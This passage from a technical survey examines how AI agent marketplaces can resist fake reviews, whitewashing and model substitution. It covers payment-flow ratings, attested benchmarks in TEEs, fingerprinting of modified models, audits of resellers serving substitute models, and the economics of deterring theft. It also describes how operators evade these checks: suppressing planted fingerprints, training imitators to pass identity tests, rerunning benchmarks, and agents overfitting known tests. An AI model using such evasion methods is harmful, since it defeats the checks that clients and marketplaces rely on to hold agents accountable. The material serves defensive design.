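| Naming emotions, exact match | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Naming emotions, with partial credit | 34.9% | 33.9% |

The gain was large only in mathematics, where MiniRep beat every competitor in 84 of the 112 combinations. It was 7.5 points ahead there even without an attack, so much of the advantage probably comes from choosing better answers rather than resisting manipulation. The experiments tested the system as a whole, so the cap's contribution is unknown. The agents answered separately, without discussion.

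MiniRep needs information about which model each agent runs. Its designers assume a registry can supply this, but operators can make false entries, so attested weights would be a better source.

A marketplace could apply the same cap to reviews. If all reviewers with the same model weights together counted for at most ten ordinary ratings, the thousand purchasing agents would count as ten. But honest clients who used that model would share the allowance. With 300 of them, the fake reviewers would still have 77% of the group's influence. The cap would also be less useful against an operator who mixed models, since running reviewers on seven different models would give them seven allowances.

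### Following payments from a client's own history

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by the payments that connect it to the client asking for the rating, and ignores posted reviews. It uses payments because an operator can cheaply pay its own accounts, but paying an honest business costs real money.

Suppose a firm has paid a translation agent $4 and is considering the bookkeeper. Anduin looks for other clients who have paid both. One has paid each of them $8, and another has paid each of them $1. Each payment acts like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and the rating is the most that can flow from the firm to the bookkeeper. In the basic version, the rating is 4, because everything has to pass through the firm's own $4 payment. Another version multiplies the capacity of that first pipe by the number of clients who have paid both. There are two such clients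 here, so the rating rises to 8.

A fake client must pay the translation agent to join this network, and the operator doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at outside providers cannot raise its rating above m, however many accounts it creates. The proof is consistent with the result that Prost cites, because Anduin does not treat all names alike and gives special weight to each client's own payments.

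The test used 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of its request. For 813 buyers who later tried a new provider, the test measured whether each method had ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of taking first place everywhere |
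|---|---|---|
| Count every buyer a provider has had | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count buyers who share a provider with the client | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, version with multiplied capacity | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin was about as accurate as the second method and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. A place in the top 25 cost $554 under Anduin but only $310 under the first method, even though the first method looks safest. An attacker interested only in the biggest buyer could get first place under Anduin for $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent.

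The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the client has already paid. That assumption fails in the bookkeeping case, because the firm has already paid the bookkeeper that stole from it. The operator's accounts could send money to the old bookkeeper and then to its new name, paying only fees, and the firm would see a well-connected newcomer. To prevent this, the firm would first have to remove the old bookkeeper from its trusted providers.

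Anduin also has no way to submit complaints, and it measures success by what buyers chose next, not by whether they were satisfied. A client with no payments gets no ratings. Anduin seems best suited to finding candidates, whose attested records a client could then read.

### Limiting how much a good reputation puts at risk

Another approach is to limit the damage from false ratings that succeed. *AgentValve* describes a network in which each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others. If the firm trusts an auditor's agent for $100, and that agent trusts the bookkeeper for $30, the firm can pay the bookkeeper at most $30 by that route. A thousand fake agents connected to the firm only through the bookkeeper would share the same $30 limit.

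A payment reserves the trust it uses, so two clients can't rely on the same $30 of trust at once. The payer then gives feedback tied to that payment's receipt. Good feedback frees the reserved trust and creates a direct link worth the amount paid, while bad feedback uses it up permanently. New providers can buy a little trust with a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they buy. This is close to the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered, and a whitewasher would have to pay it again under each new name.

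In tests with up to 10,000 fake agents, the amount honest clients could lose stayed constant. Under two simpler policies, one that counted positive ratings and one that added up reported payments, that amount grew in proportion to the number of fakes. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

However, the system may reject honest payments. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, it approved only half of the sampled payments under its loosest settings, and 44% were impossible under any settings because the participants hadn't extended enough trust. On larger, denser artificial networks, it approved nearly all of them. Malicious buyers can also use up honest agents' trust by paying them and then giving bad feedback.

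The limit caps what clients could lose at one moment, not their total losses over time. If a client gives no feedback before the deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again, so an agent whose theft goes unnoticed can steal again. The limit also covers only what clients pay the agent, whereas the bookkeeper stole money meant for a supplier. To protect the firm, the marketplace would also have to limit how much of the firm's money the agent could move.

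These remedies can work together. Payment paths could determine whose ratings a client sees, a cap could keep copies of one model from dominating those ratings, and an exposure limit could limit the losses from a mistaken judgment.

### Separate records for separate jobs

Even honest reviews may be about the wrong skill. The bookkeeper got its forty reviews for matching invoices, so they are little help in judging whether letting it send payments is safe. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to outcomes that somebody checked thoroughly.

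In the proposal's example, one software agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed success in 85% of the audits. For an important audit, the second agent is the better choice despite its shorter history. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in experiments, and nobody has settled how to measure the strength of a check.

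For the bookkeeper, each receipt would include the type of job and how the client checked it. A check recorded as "reconciled with the bank statement" would count for more than one recorded as "looked fine". The marketplace could then show separate records for invoice matching and payments under the same digest.

### Test results from inside a TEE

Test results, which do not depend on reviewers, can also be tied to a digest. Ordinarily an operator could test a strong model, publish the score and serve a weaker one. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by running the test inside a TEE. The hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the model, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the test data and the score, along with the GPU's attestation.

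A client can compare the model hash in this statement with the one in the running agent's attestation. If they match, the client knows the score belongs to the model now in use. The same system can attest an individual answer by signing hashes of the question, the model and the response.

Test data may be too large for the protected memory, and whoever controls the server could alter records on disk after the system checks them but before it uses them. The system therefore hashes each record together with its position as it reads the data. It combines the hashes into a result that doesn't depend on the reading order but changes if a record is altered or moved.

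On an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, a multiple-choice test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 7.9 minutes with attestation instead of 7.7. Leaving the test data on disk raised the extra time to about 11%. A single answer took 43 seconds with attestation instead of 15, mainly because the system hashed the whole model. For 50 questions in ten conversations, the total was 256 seconds instead of 227. These figures exclude the slowdown from the TEE itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, so a forger with a stolen attestation key could invent a score.

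The bookkeeper is more than a model. Sun and colleagues argue that a capability claim must match the complete configuration of the deployed agent and state how long it remains valid. The signed statement would therefore need to cover something like

agent digest ‖ hash of the test data ‖ hash of the grading program ‖ score ‖ nonce

Without the digest, the operator could test the bookkeeper with a careful prompt and deploy it with a careless one.

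An attested score can still mislead if the operator runs the test twenty times and publishes the best result. The marketplace should therefore start each test itself and record every attempt. It should count an interrupted attempt as a failure, because the operator controls the server and can switch it off when a test goes badly. It should also write new questions after the operator has committed to a digest. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents can overfit to known tests and pass them without being competent.

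With these precautions, a test could replace a track record for work that has clear right answers and that the marketplace can imitate realistically. To test invoice matching, for example, the marketplace could generate thousands of invoices, with deliberate errors in some, and learn more in an afternoon than from forty reviews. An honest newcomer could then get this kind of work without first building a reputation, and an operator who had installed a security patch could repeat the test instead of waiting for new reviews.

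Tests are a poor substitute where failures are rare or deliberate. As with replay checks, an agent that passes every test may still fail occasionally, even if the tests resemble real work. An agent built to steal only from one supplier, or only from payments above $50,000, could pass every time. A test also cannot cover what the agent learns afterwards. The marketplace might therefore let a new bookkeeping agent match invoices based on its test score, but keep its payment limit low until it has receipts from clients who checked where their money went.

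## Recognising a modified model by its weights or its answers

The hash of the bookkeeper's weights ties the complaint to its model only until the operator changes a weight. If the operator adds a thousandth to one weight out of billions, the hash changes completely but the agent behaves as before. Routine maintenance also changes the hash. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory, and fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. After light quantization or fine-tuning, the model behaves much the same but has a new hash and no record, so whitewashing becomes easy again.

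A marketplace can't treat every altered model as suspicious, because honest people routinely alter models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 463 further-trained and 230 quantized versions of only five public models. Hashes alone would not show that any of these 693 models are related.

A fingerprint should still identify a model after it has been modified. A verifier can compare two models' weights, compare their answers to chosen questions, or look for a secret response planted during training.

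### False matches and missed matches

A false match links two unrelated models, while a missed match fails to link a model to the one it came from. Who these errors harm depends on what is in the old model's record.

| | The old record contains complaints | The old record contains good reviews |
|---|---|---|
| False match | An honest newcomer takes the blame for a stranger's theft | A newcomer gets praise it did not earn, and clients trust it too much |
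| Missed match | The thief starts afresh, and the next client is at risk | An honest operator loses its reviews after an update |

Operators want to keep their good reviews when they modify a model, so they will usually help prove that the new version came from the old one, for instance by showing both to the marketplace. They have no such motive when the record contains a theft. Fingerprinting is therefore hardest for complaints, because it has to work against an operator who is trying to defeat it.

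### Comparing the weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test whether two models share an ancestor using nothing but their weights. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the numbers passing through. In the simplest case, one matrix of weights, W_in, spreads the incoming numbers over many hidden units, and a second, W_out, brings them back. The method starts by multiplying the two:

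M = W_out × W_in

Somebody could disguise a model simply by reordering its hidden units, or by doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out. Nearly every stored number would change, but the model would behave the same. The multiplication guards against this because the changes cancel out in the product.

The next step splits M into two parts:

M = (tr(M) / d) × I + E

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training produces the first part in every model of this type, so it can't be used to tell whether two models are related. A verifier that used it alone did slightly worse than guessing. The remainder, E, differs from one training run to the next but largely survives later changes. The method pairs up the blocks of the two models, computes the cosine similarity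 of each pair's remainders (how closely they point in the same direction), and averages the results. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

In one benchmark, Thakur and Khoury trained small models of about 30 million parameters and altered them by further training, by rounding the weights to 8 or 6 bits, and by deleting up to 70% of the weights. All 21 descendants scored higher than all 24 unrelated models. Three of the unrelated models had been distilled, meaning that they started from fresh weights and learned to imitate an original's answers. The method also correctly classified ten full-sized public models, three descended from Llama 2 and seven built to the same design but trained independently.

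The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The threshold is the highest score that any of n independently trained models reaches, and the chance that another unrelated model beats it is at most

1 / (n + 1)

With seven independent models, the guaranteed limit on false matches is one in eight. To lower that limit to 1%, a marketplace would need 99 independently trained models with the same number of blocks and the same width. For most designs, nobody has trained that many. The wide gap between the two groups of scores is better evidence than the guarantee.

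The test shows only that two models share an ancestor. If the bookkeeper's model is a fine-tuned Llama, the test would link it to every other agent built on the same Llama, including a competitor's honest one. The marketplace would need to know whether a newcomer's model descends from the bookkeeper's or only from Llama. It might find out by subtracting Llama's weights from both models and comparing the differences. But the benchmarks paired each descendant with its original, so they don't show how well this would work on two descendants of the same original.

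A much shorter summary of the weights may be enough for some purposes. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) records only how widely the weights spread in each of four attention matrices per layer, or 128 numbers for a 32-layer model. (Attention is the part of a model that relates words to one another.) The method rescales these numbers and compares their pattern across the layers with that of another model.

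### Comparing answers to trivial questions

Outsiders usually can't see an agent's weights, and its answers are a poorer source. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, cite a comparison in which methods based on weights were nearly perfect and methods based on answers were less reliable. They explain this with a single unit of a network, whose output is

Y = f(W × X + K)

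where X is the input, W and K are weights, and f is a non-linear function. Because f compresses its input, different values of W can give similar outputs. Shao and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the rate at which Y changes with X carries more than four times as much information about W as Y itself. Their method, ZeroPrint, therefore swaps words in a question for near-synonyms and measures how the answers shift.

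Plain answers can still reveal a good deal about which model gave them. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models to make random choices, such as naming a number, colour or animal, or flipping a coin. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 all thirty times.

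Bruckner used ten such questions in four languages, normally asking each 30 times. For each question, the fingerprint is the distribution of answers, P for one model and Q for the other. If M is now the average of the two distributions, the distance between them is

½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is about 0.31. Averaged over all questions, the distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models' answers.

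A verifier accepts a claimed identity if the distance is below a threshold. The table lists error rates at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

| Question-and-language combinations | Approximate number of queries | Rate of each error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The whole study used 326,047 answers and cost $34.44, so a marketplace could afford to fingerprint every agent at registration. Keeping those fingerprints would matter because the operator may have shut down the old model by the time anyone wants to compare it with the new one.

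The method is better at confirming a model's identity than at recognising a modified model's family. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. One heavily retrained descendant of Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. In 10 of 34 cases, copies of the same model run by two different companies were at least as far apart as some pairs of different models. Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, so these error rates don't apply to agents that use them.

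### Questions designed to find descendants

Hu and colleagues designed their questions specifically to detect whether one model descends from another. Each question asks for a random word and ends with a string of text. A computer search adjusts this string until the original model is slightly more likely to answer with one word, such as "lamp", than with another, such as "river". Because the difference is slight, an unrelated model is about as likely to favour the second word as the first. The search also makes all other words unlikely, so that a small change to the model doesn't make a third word more likely than both.

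Each question gives one bit, depending on which of the two words the model outputs more often. The verifier compares 300 such bits from the suspect with those of the original. Even unrelated models will agree on some bits, so the verifier first measures how often models known to be unrelated agree, then sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above their average agreement rate.

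Across the 693 altered models, the test recognised between 81% and 98% of descendants, depending on the original and the kind of change. The false match rate never exceeded 1.5%. The models it missed had often deteriorated badly. For example, the missed descendants of one Mistral model scored around 20% lower on general tests. An operator who avoided recognition this way would probably be selling a worse bookkeeping agent.

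Getting the bits from answers alone takes 30,000 queries, because each question has to be repeated 100 times. If the service reports the probabilities of its words, 300 queries are enough. Preparing the questions takes about 60 hours on one GPU and requires the original model's weights, so the marketplace would have to do it before the operator had a reason to withhold them. The questions must also stay secret, because someone who knew them exactly could train a model to escape the test. Knowing only the general method was almost never enough to do so.

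### Identifying the model behind an agent

An agent's system prompt affects its answers, and outsiders often can't see it. A bookkeeping agent might also refuse to name a random animal. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, therefore ask questions that fit the agent's job. For the bookkeeper, one could be how to handle an invoice that doesn't match its purchase order. AdaptPrint then compares the agent with known models in three ways:

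1. It puts the same question to every candidate and compares the answers.
2. It shows each candidate the beginning of the agent's answer, has the candidate finish it, and compares the result with the agent's own ending.
3. It asks the agent and the candidates a follow-up question, with the agent's first answer in view.

The second and third comparisons reduce the effect of the hidden prompt, because the candidates continue from text that the prompt has already shaped. The method weights similarity in meaning and in wording equally and picks the candidate with the highest total.

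Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. One initial question identified the right model 56% to 66% of the time, and three raised this to 80.6%. The right model was among the top five 92.1% of the time. Three questions require only six queries to the agent, and the whole procedure costs about $0.044. ZeroPrint scored 48.1% in the same test.

To trace a thief, this approach needs the candidate models to be running, so the marketplace could compare a newcomer with public models but not with a private one that its operator had withdrawn. It may also pick the wrong model when the true one isn't on the list. AdaptPrint can return "none of these" if the top two scores are too close, but requiring a wider gap also rejects more correct identifications. With two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, each under six sampling settings, it identified the original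 in 8 of 12 cases.

### Planting a secret response

A developer can also put a fingerprint into a model on purpose. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The developer chooses pairs of secret questions and answers, and trains the model until it gives each answer reliably. For example, it might answer "Which harbour did the grey ledger leave from?" with "Valparaíso". To check a suspect model later, the developer asks the question and looks for the answer.

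Early schemes used gibberish questions, which anyone watching the traffic could spot. Newer ones use natural questions with unlikely answers, and *CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. The verifier can require the reply to begin with the exact answer or accept a keyword anywhere in it. The stricter rule produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

Planted responses often survive routine changes to a model. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they still worked after quantization, and most models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. Small changes to the question are a bigger problem for some schemes. *EverTracer* (2025) tested random deletion of 5% or 10% of a question's characters and found that even slight deletions could disable a scheme that relied on finely tuned text. In similar tests from *CTCC*, another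 scheme held up on Llama 2 but deteriorated sharply on Llama 3.

Nasery and colleagues studied hosts that try to keep the model they run from being recognised. Against ten schemes, such a host suppressed 65% to 100% of the secret responses, with little loss of quality.

Planting a fingerprint seems a poor fit for reputation even without that result. The bookkeeper's operator has no reason to plant one in a model it may need to disown. The developer of the underlying public model might plant one, but it would appear in every agent built on that model. Every check also reveals the secret question to whoever runs the suspect model. Anyone who learns both the question and its answer could train an unrelated model to give the same answer and so frame its operator.

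### What audits of model sellers have found

Most evidence on how these methods work in practice comes from people checking whether a company serves the model it advertises. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models. Their method, Model Equality Testing, checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Bruckner cites their finding that 11 of the services gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. A service can fail the test because it runs a different model, but also because it quantizes the model or uses different settings.

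In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. They mainly used LLMmap, which recognises a model from its answers to a few carefully chosen questions. Of the 24 combinations of model and service, 11 failed the check and three more matched the claimed model unusually poorly. Two services claimed to offer GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

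To measure the error rates, the team set up six services of its own, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap rejected the genuine model in 3% of checks and accepted a substitute in 5%. For MET, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%. At LLMmap's 3% false rejection rate, 24 honest services would produce about one failure, so chance is a poor explanation for the 11 failures observed.

Four of the 11 do not look like fraud, however. In each, the apparent substitute was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap. LLMmap may have confused closely related models, or the service may have sent requests to whatever model it had available.

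The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash matter most for reputation. LLMmap recognised the model at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through those services and 84% through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but a client who relied on the model's good record would have got far worse answers from a service that passed the fingerprint check.

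LLMmap's low error rates also depend on the set-up. In Li and colleagues' test, with 27 candidates and unfamiliar system prompts, LLMmap identified the right model only 36.6% of the time. A marketplace would have to measure error rates on agents like the ones it lists, because those measured on bare models could be far too low.

### Imitation and long conversations

Operators can also train a model to resemble another. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, trained weaker models to pass as stronger ones. The imitators passed LLMmap's check 76% to 95% of the time when both models came from the same family, but never more than 6% of the time across families. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The imitators remained about as weak as before on general tests, so a client who pays for an agent because of the stronger model's record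 could receive work from the weaker one.

A model can imitate another without any training. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model begin a conversation and another continue it. The second model picked up the first one's style, which made it harder to recognise. A classifier detected DeepSeek standing in for Claude Sonnet 97% of the time in conversations DeepSeek had begun itself, but only 72% of the time after a handover. When the stand-in was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

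Trivial questions like Bruckner's still exposed the substitutes, but in long conversations the test also rejected genuine models. Asked for a random digit, a genuine Gemma model answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. With a threshold set on fresh conversations, the test wrongly rejected Gemma every time and Claude Sonnet 28% of the time. This would affect a bookkeeping agent that works from months of saved messages. Tian also found that a simple classifier could pick out 98% of the common test questions, although Bruckner had expected such questions to blend in with ordinary traffic. An operator could therefore send them to the genuine model.

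Tian's remedy is to compare replies to the same conversation. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times, then ranks the suspect's reply and the four official ones by how closely each resembles the claimed model. A genuine reply comes last one time in five by chance, so a single turn is weak evidence. A genuine model would come last four turns in a row in only one of 625 conversations. In a test on two commercial models, the method wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest conversations and detected 81% of substitutes after four turns, at a cost of about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. It requires access to a genuine copy of the model, which a marketplace would have for Claude but not for a thief's private model.

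### From error rates to accusations

An error rate of a few percent may be acceptable to a client checking one supplier. It's a more serious problem for a marketplace that screens every newcomer for disguised thieves, because most newcomers are honest. Suppose a thousand agents register in a month and ten of them are altered versions of the bookkeeper. If Bruckner's 7.3% applied to altered models, which is optimistic, the test would catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 72 honest newcomers.

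Comparing each newcomer with many old models makes this worse. If a hundred models have complaints against them and each comparison independently has a 1% chance of a false match, an honest newcomer has a 63% chance of matching at least one. The marketplace could reasonably use answers to decide which newcomers to examine more closely, but it should have stronger evidence before it moves a complaint to somebody else's record.

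### Comparing weights inside a TEE

The stronger evidence is in the weights, which operators of private models will not want to hand over. One proposal is to run the descent test inside a TEE, much as Chantasantitam and colleagues run benchmarks. It could work like this:

1. When an agent registers, a public comparison program starts in a TEE, reads the agent's weights and confirms that they match the hash in the agent's attestation.
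2. The program computes the model's fingerprint, such as Thakur and Khoury's remainders, and stores it encrypted. Only the same program, running in a TEE, can get the key.
3. When a newcomer registers, the program compares its fingerprint with the stored ones.
4. The hardware signs the result, which the marketplace files with the newcomer's record.

The signed statement would contain the program's measurement together with

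hash of the new weights ‖ hash of the old weights ‖ score ‖ nonce

Clients could then check that the first hash matches the weights in the running agent's attestation.

The marketplace would learn the score without seeing either model. The check would not use the model's answers, which the operator could fake, and neither the system prompt nor the conversation history would affect the result. The fingerprint must be taken at registration, because after a theft the operator has a strong incentive to get rid of the old weights.

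For a model with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, the remainders contain about 537 million numbers, or roughly a gigabyte, which would be manageable to store. The 128-number summary would take almost no space and reveal much less if it leaked, but somebody would first have to measure how often it produces false matches among thousands of models.

The operator could send the encrypted weights to a TEE in an approved data centre for comparison, since a physical attack on the operator's own server could forge the result. This would protect the test, but an operator with a stolen attestation key could still submit one set of weights for testing and run the agent on another at home.

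A thief could still start again with an unrelated public model and the same prompt, and the test would correctly find no connection. Distillation would also get past the test, because the new model has fresh weights however closely it imitates the old one, but training a model is much more work than changing one number. Removing whole layers is easier than distillation, and Thakur and Khoury's test can't compare models of different shapes, so the marketplace would have to fall back on questions like those of Hu and colleagues.

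The test also requires access to the weights. An operator who builds a bookkeeping agent on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic never receives them, so the provider would have to run the comparison. Without the provider's help, the marketplace can only question the agent and accept the higher error rates.

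## When an attested record deters misconduct

Attestation lets an agent prove that it is running model X, but it cannot force an agent with a bad record to identify itself. An operator whose bookkeeping agent has forty good reviews will attest its digest because the reviews bring in work. After a theft, the same operator can stop offering attestations, or change one word of the prompt and truthfully attest a new digest that has no record.

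A complaint therefore harms the operator only if clients distrust both agents that offer no attestation and agents with an unfamiliar digest. Clients may not be suspicious enough of missing attestations on their own, even though an agent that shows no record probably has something to hide if every agent with a good record shows it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A marketplace would be safer building the distrust into its rules than leaving it to each client.

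Rejecting agents without an attestation is simple, but it excludes operators who lack the hardware. Distrusting unfamiliar digests is harder to do fairly, because an honest newcomer's digest is unfamiliar too. Windows SmartScreen does something similar with downloaded files, recording each file's reputation under its hash. As text/plain's *SmartScreen Application Reputation, with Pictures* (2023) explains, adding one byte to a malicious file changes its reputation from malicious to unknown. A list of known bad files would miss the altered copy, so SmartScreen also warns about files it does not recognise.

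An operator with a bad record can keep it or start again, and will choose whichever leaves the operator better off. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, such an operator therefore never has to accept worse treatment than a newcomer gets.

### Weighing one theft against future fees

Gatta and colleagues model this choice. In each period, an agent either works honestly or cheats once and starts again with a poor reputation. The model uses the following quantities, with volume measured as a share of the most business an agent could have.

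| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Reputation level: how good the ratings are, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| M | Depth of the record: how much evidence supports the ratings, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| v | Volume of business that clients entrust to the agent | √(F × M) |
| θ | Share of that volume a cheat can take | 0.7 |
| f | Share an honest agent earns in fees | 0.06 |
| R | Fixed cost of starting again | 0.05 |
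| S | Stake, as a share of volume, which a cheat forfeits | Varies |
| a | Cost of tying up one unit of stake for one period | Varies |

An agent with excellent ratings (F = 0.9) but little evidence behind them (M = 0.1) gets 30% of the maximum volume. With the same ratings and more evidence (M = 0.9), it gets 90%.

Looking only at the current period, cheating pays better than honesty if

(θ − f − (1 − a)S) × v > R

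This leaves out the cost of doing the work well, which would further increase the gain from cheating. With the baseline values and no stake, the condition holds once v exceeds about 0.08, so almost any established agent would gain by cheating if it had no future to consider.

The full comparison adds that future. Let β be the discount factor, meaning what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today, and let V be the value of all later profits from a given reputation. Cheating is the better choice if

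(θ − S)v − R + βV(after cheating) > (f − aS)v − cost of the work + βV(after honest work)

A better reputation increases both sides. It brings in more business, so the agent has more future fees to lose, but clients also entrust it with more money that it could steal. Which effect is stronger depends on how patient the operator is. Suppose reputations change very slowly and there is no stake. An extra unit of business then adds θ to a one-off theft, while honest fees on it are worth f in every period, or f / (1 − β) in total. Temptation grows with reputation if

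θ > f / (1 − β)

With β at 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 and the theft only 0.7, so a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest, and cheating is never the better choice, whatever the volume of business. With β at 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6. At the other baseline values, cheating then becomes the better choice once the agent has about 45% of the maximum business. In that case, a client who looked only at the agent's ratings would trust it most when its incentive to steal was strongest.

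These figures depend on reputations changing slowly, so that an agent that starts again stays small. When Gatta and colleagues let reputations change faster, temptation rose with reputation in some ranges and fell in others. The results are theoretical, and nobody has yet fitted the model to a real market of agents.

The comparison also depends on how much reputation survives a theft. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when it forced an agent to start from scratch than when the agent kept its name and part of its standing. This matters for attested records because they are meant to keep an agent's history attached. If the bookkeeper has forty five-star reviews and the robbed firm leaves a one-star review, the plain average falls only to 4.9. The marketplace has to let one proven theft outweigh the good reviews, or the operator could escape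 the penalty without changing names.

A reputation system can also penalise well-rated agents more heavily. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which buyers scrutinised trusted sellers less, so the same lie drew fewer complaints. Their rule penalised sellers only for complaints above the level that honest sellers get by mistake. To offset the weaker scrutiny, it made the penalty for the same excess 4.6 times as severe at the highest rating as at the lowest. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

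Exposure limits like those in *AgentValve* work on the other side of the comparison, by reducing what a thief can take.

### What it costs to start again

A simpler example shows how much depends on the treatment of newcomers. Suppose an agent earns a profit of 100 per period and the discount factor is 0.95. After a theft it starts again and earns nothing for T periods, then returns to its old income. The restart costs

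100 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^T)

A theft would bring in 1,000, after subtracting any immediate costs.

| Periods without income | Cost of the restart | Does a gain of 1,000 tempt? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 430 | Yes |
| 15 | 1,020 | No |
| 20 | 1,219 | No |
| Forever | 1,900 | No |

The first row applies if a slightly altered model inherits the old standing but not the complaint. The thief then loses nothing, however well the attestation works. In the last row, even a permanent ban costs only 1,900, because profits far in the future are worth little today. No waiting period would deter a theft of 2,000, so a marketplace that lets an agent handle that much needs another safeguard.

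The table also assumes that clients notice every theft. *AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in generative AI markets, multiplies the future loss by the probability of detection, on the cautious assumption that an undetected cheat's reputation doesn't fall. If clients notice 80% of thefts, the expected loss from a 20-period wait is 975, which is less than the gain of 1,000, so theft becomes profitable again.

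Fingerprinting could allow a shorter wait. If the marketplace permanently banned any newcomer it recognised as an altered version of a thief's model, and made everyone else wait five periods, it would need to recognise only about 39% of returning thieves to make the expected cost reach 1,000. The better tests could achieve this, but only against thieves who keep the same model. A thief who switches to an unrelated public model would wait only five periods, and an honest newcomer matched by mistake would be permanently banned.

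### The same wait for honest updates

The marketplace cannot always tell a returning thief from an honest operator who has updated an agent. If every new digest must wait 20 periods, an honest update also costs 1,219. An operator who updated every 25 periods would have no income for 20 of them, and one who updated every 20 would never earn anything.

Operators would update less. It would be rational to skip any security patch that saved less than 1,219, even though marketplaces need operators to install patches against attacks such as Fabricked. Quality could also decline over time. Mittal argues that when clients trust every provider at the same average level, providers who pay for reliability earn no more than those who exaggerate, and eventually stop paying for it. The same could happen with new bookkeeping agents if all newcomers look alike for a long period.

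According to Microsoft, every new version of an unsigned program starts with no reputation in SmartScreen. Losing the SmartScreen warning can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installations, though there is no exact threshold. A developer can avoid starting from nothing by signing each version with the same verified identity, and text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) recommends using one certificate for everything so that good reputation collects in one place.

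A marketplace that required a certain number of successful jobs would keep small honest operators waiting longest, while a thief could shorten the wait by hiring their own agent. Software publishers face a similar problem when their reputation depends on the number of downloads, because a company with few customers builds it slowly. In April 2026, it audiotranskription (2026), a small German software publisher, wrote on a Microsoft forum that its installers had triggered warnings for more than four months. The company had renewed a signing certificate that had a full reputation, and antivirus programs found nothing wrong with the files.

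### Stakes, verified operators and inherited records

A marketplace could spare honest operators the wait by taking a deposit that a thief forfeits, by holding a verified person responsible, or by letting a new version keep the old version's record. The table applies each option to the example above, assuming that every theft is detected.

| Approach | What a thief loses | What an honest update costs | Main weakness |
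|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 20 periods | 1,219 | 1,219 | Penalises every update |
| Stake of 1,100 | 1,100 | Nothing extra, but the money stays locked up | Operators need capital |
| Verified operator, banned after a theft | 1,900 | Nothing | A friend can register the next agent |
| New version inherits praise and complaints | Up to 1,900 | Nothing | A thief can deny the connection |

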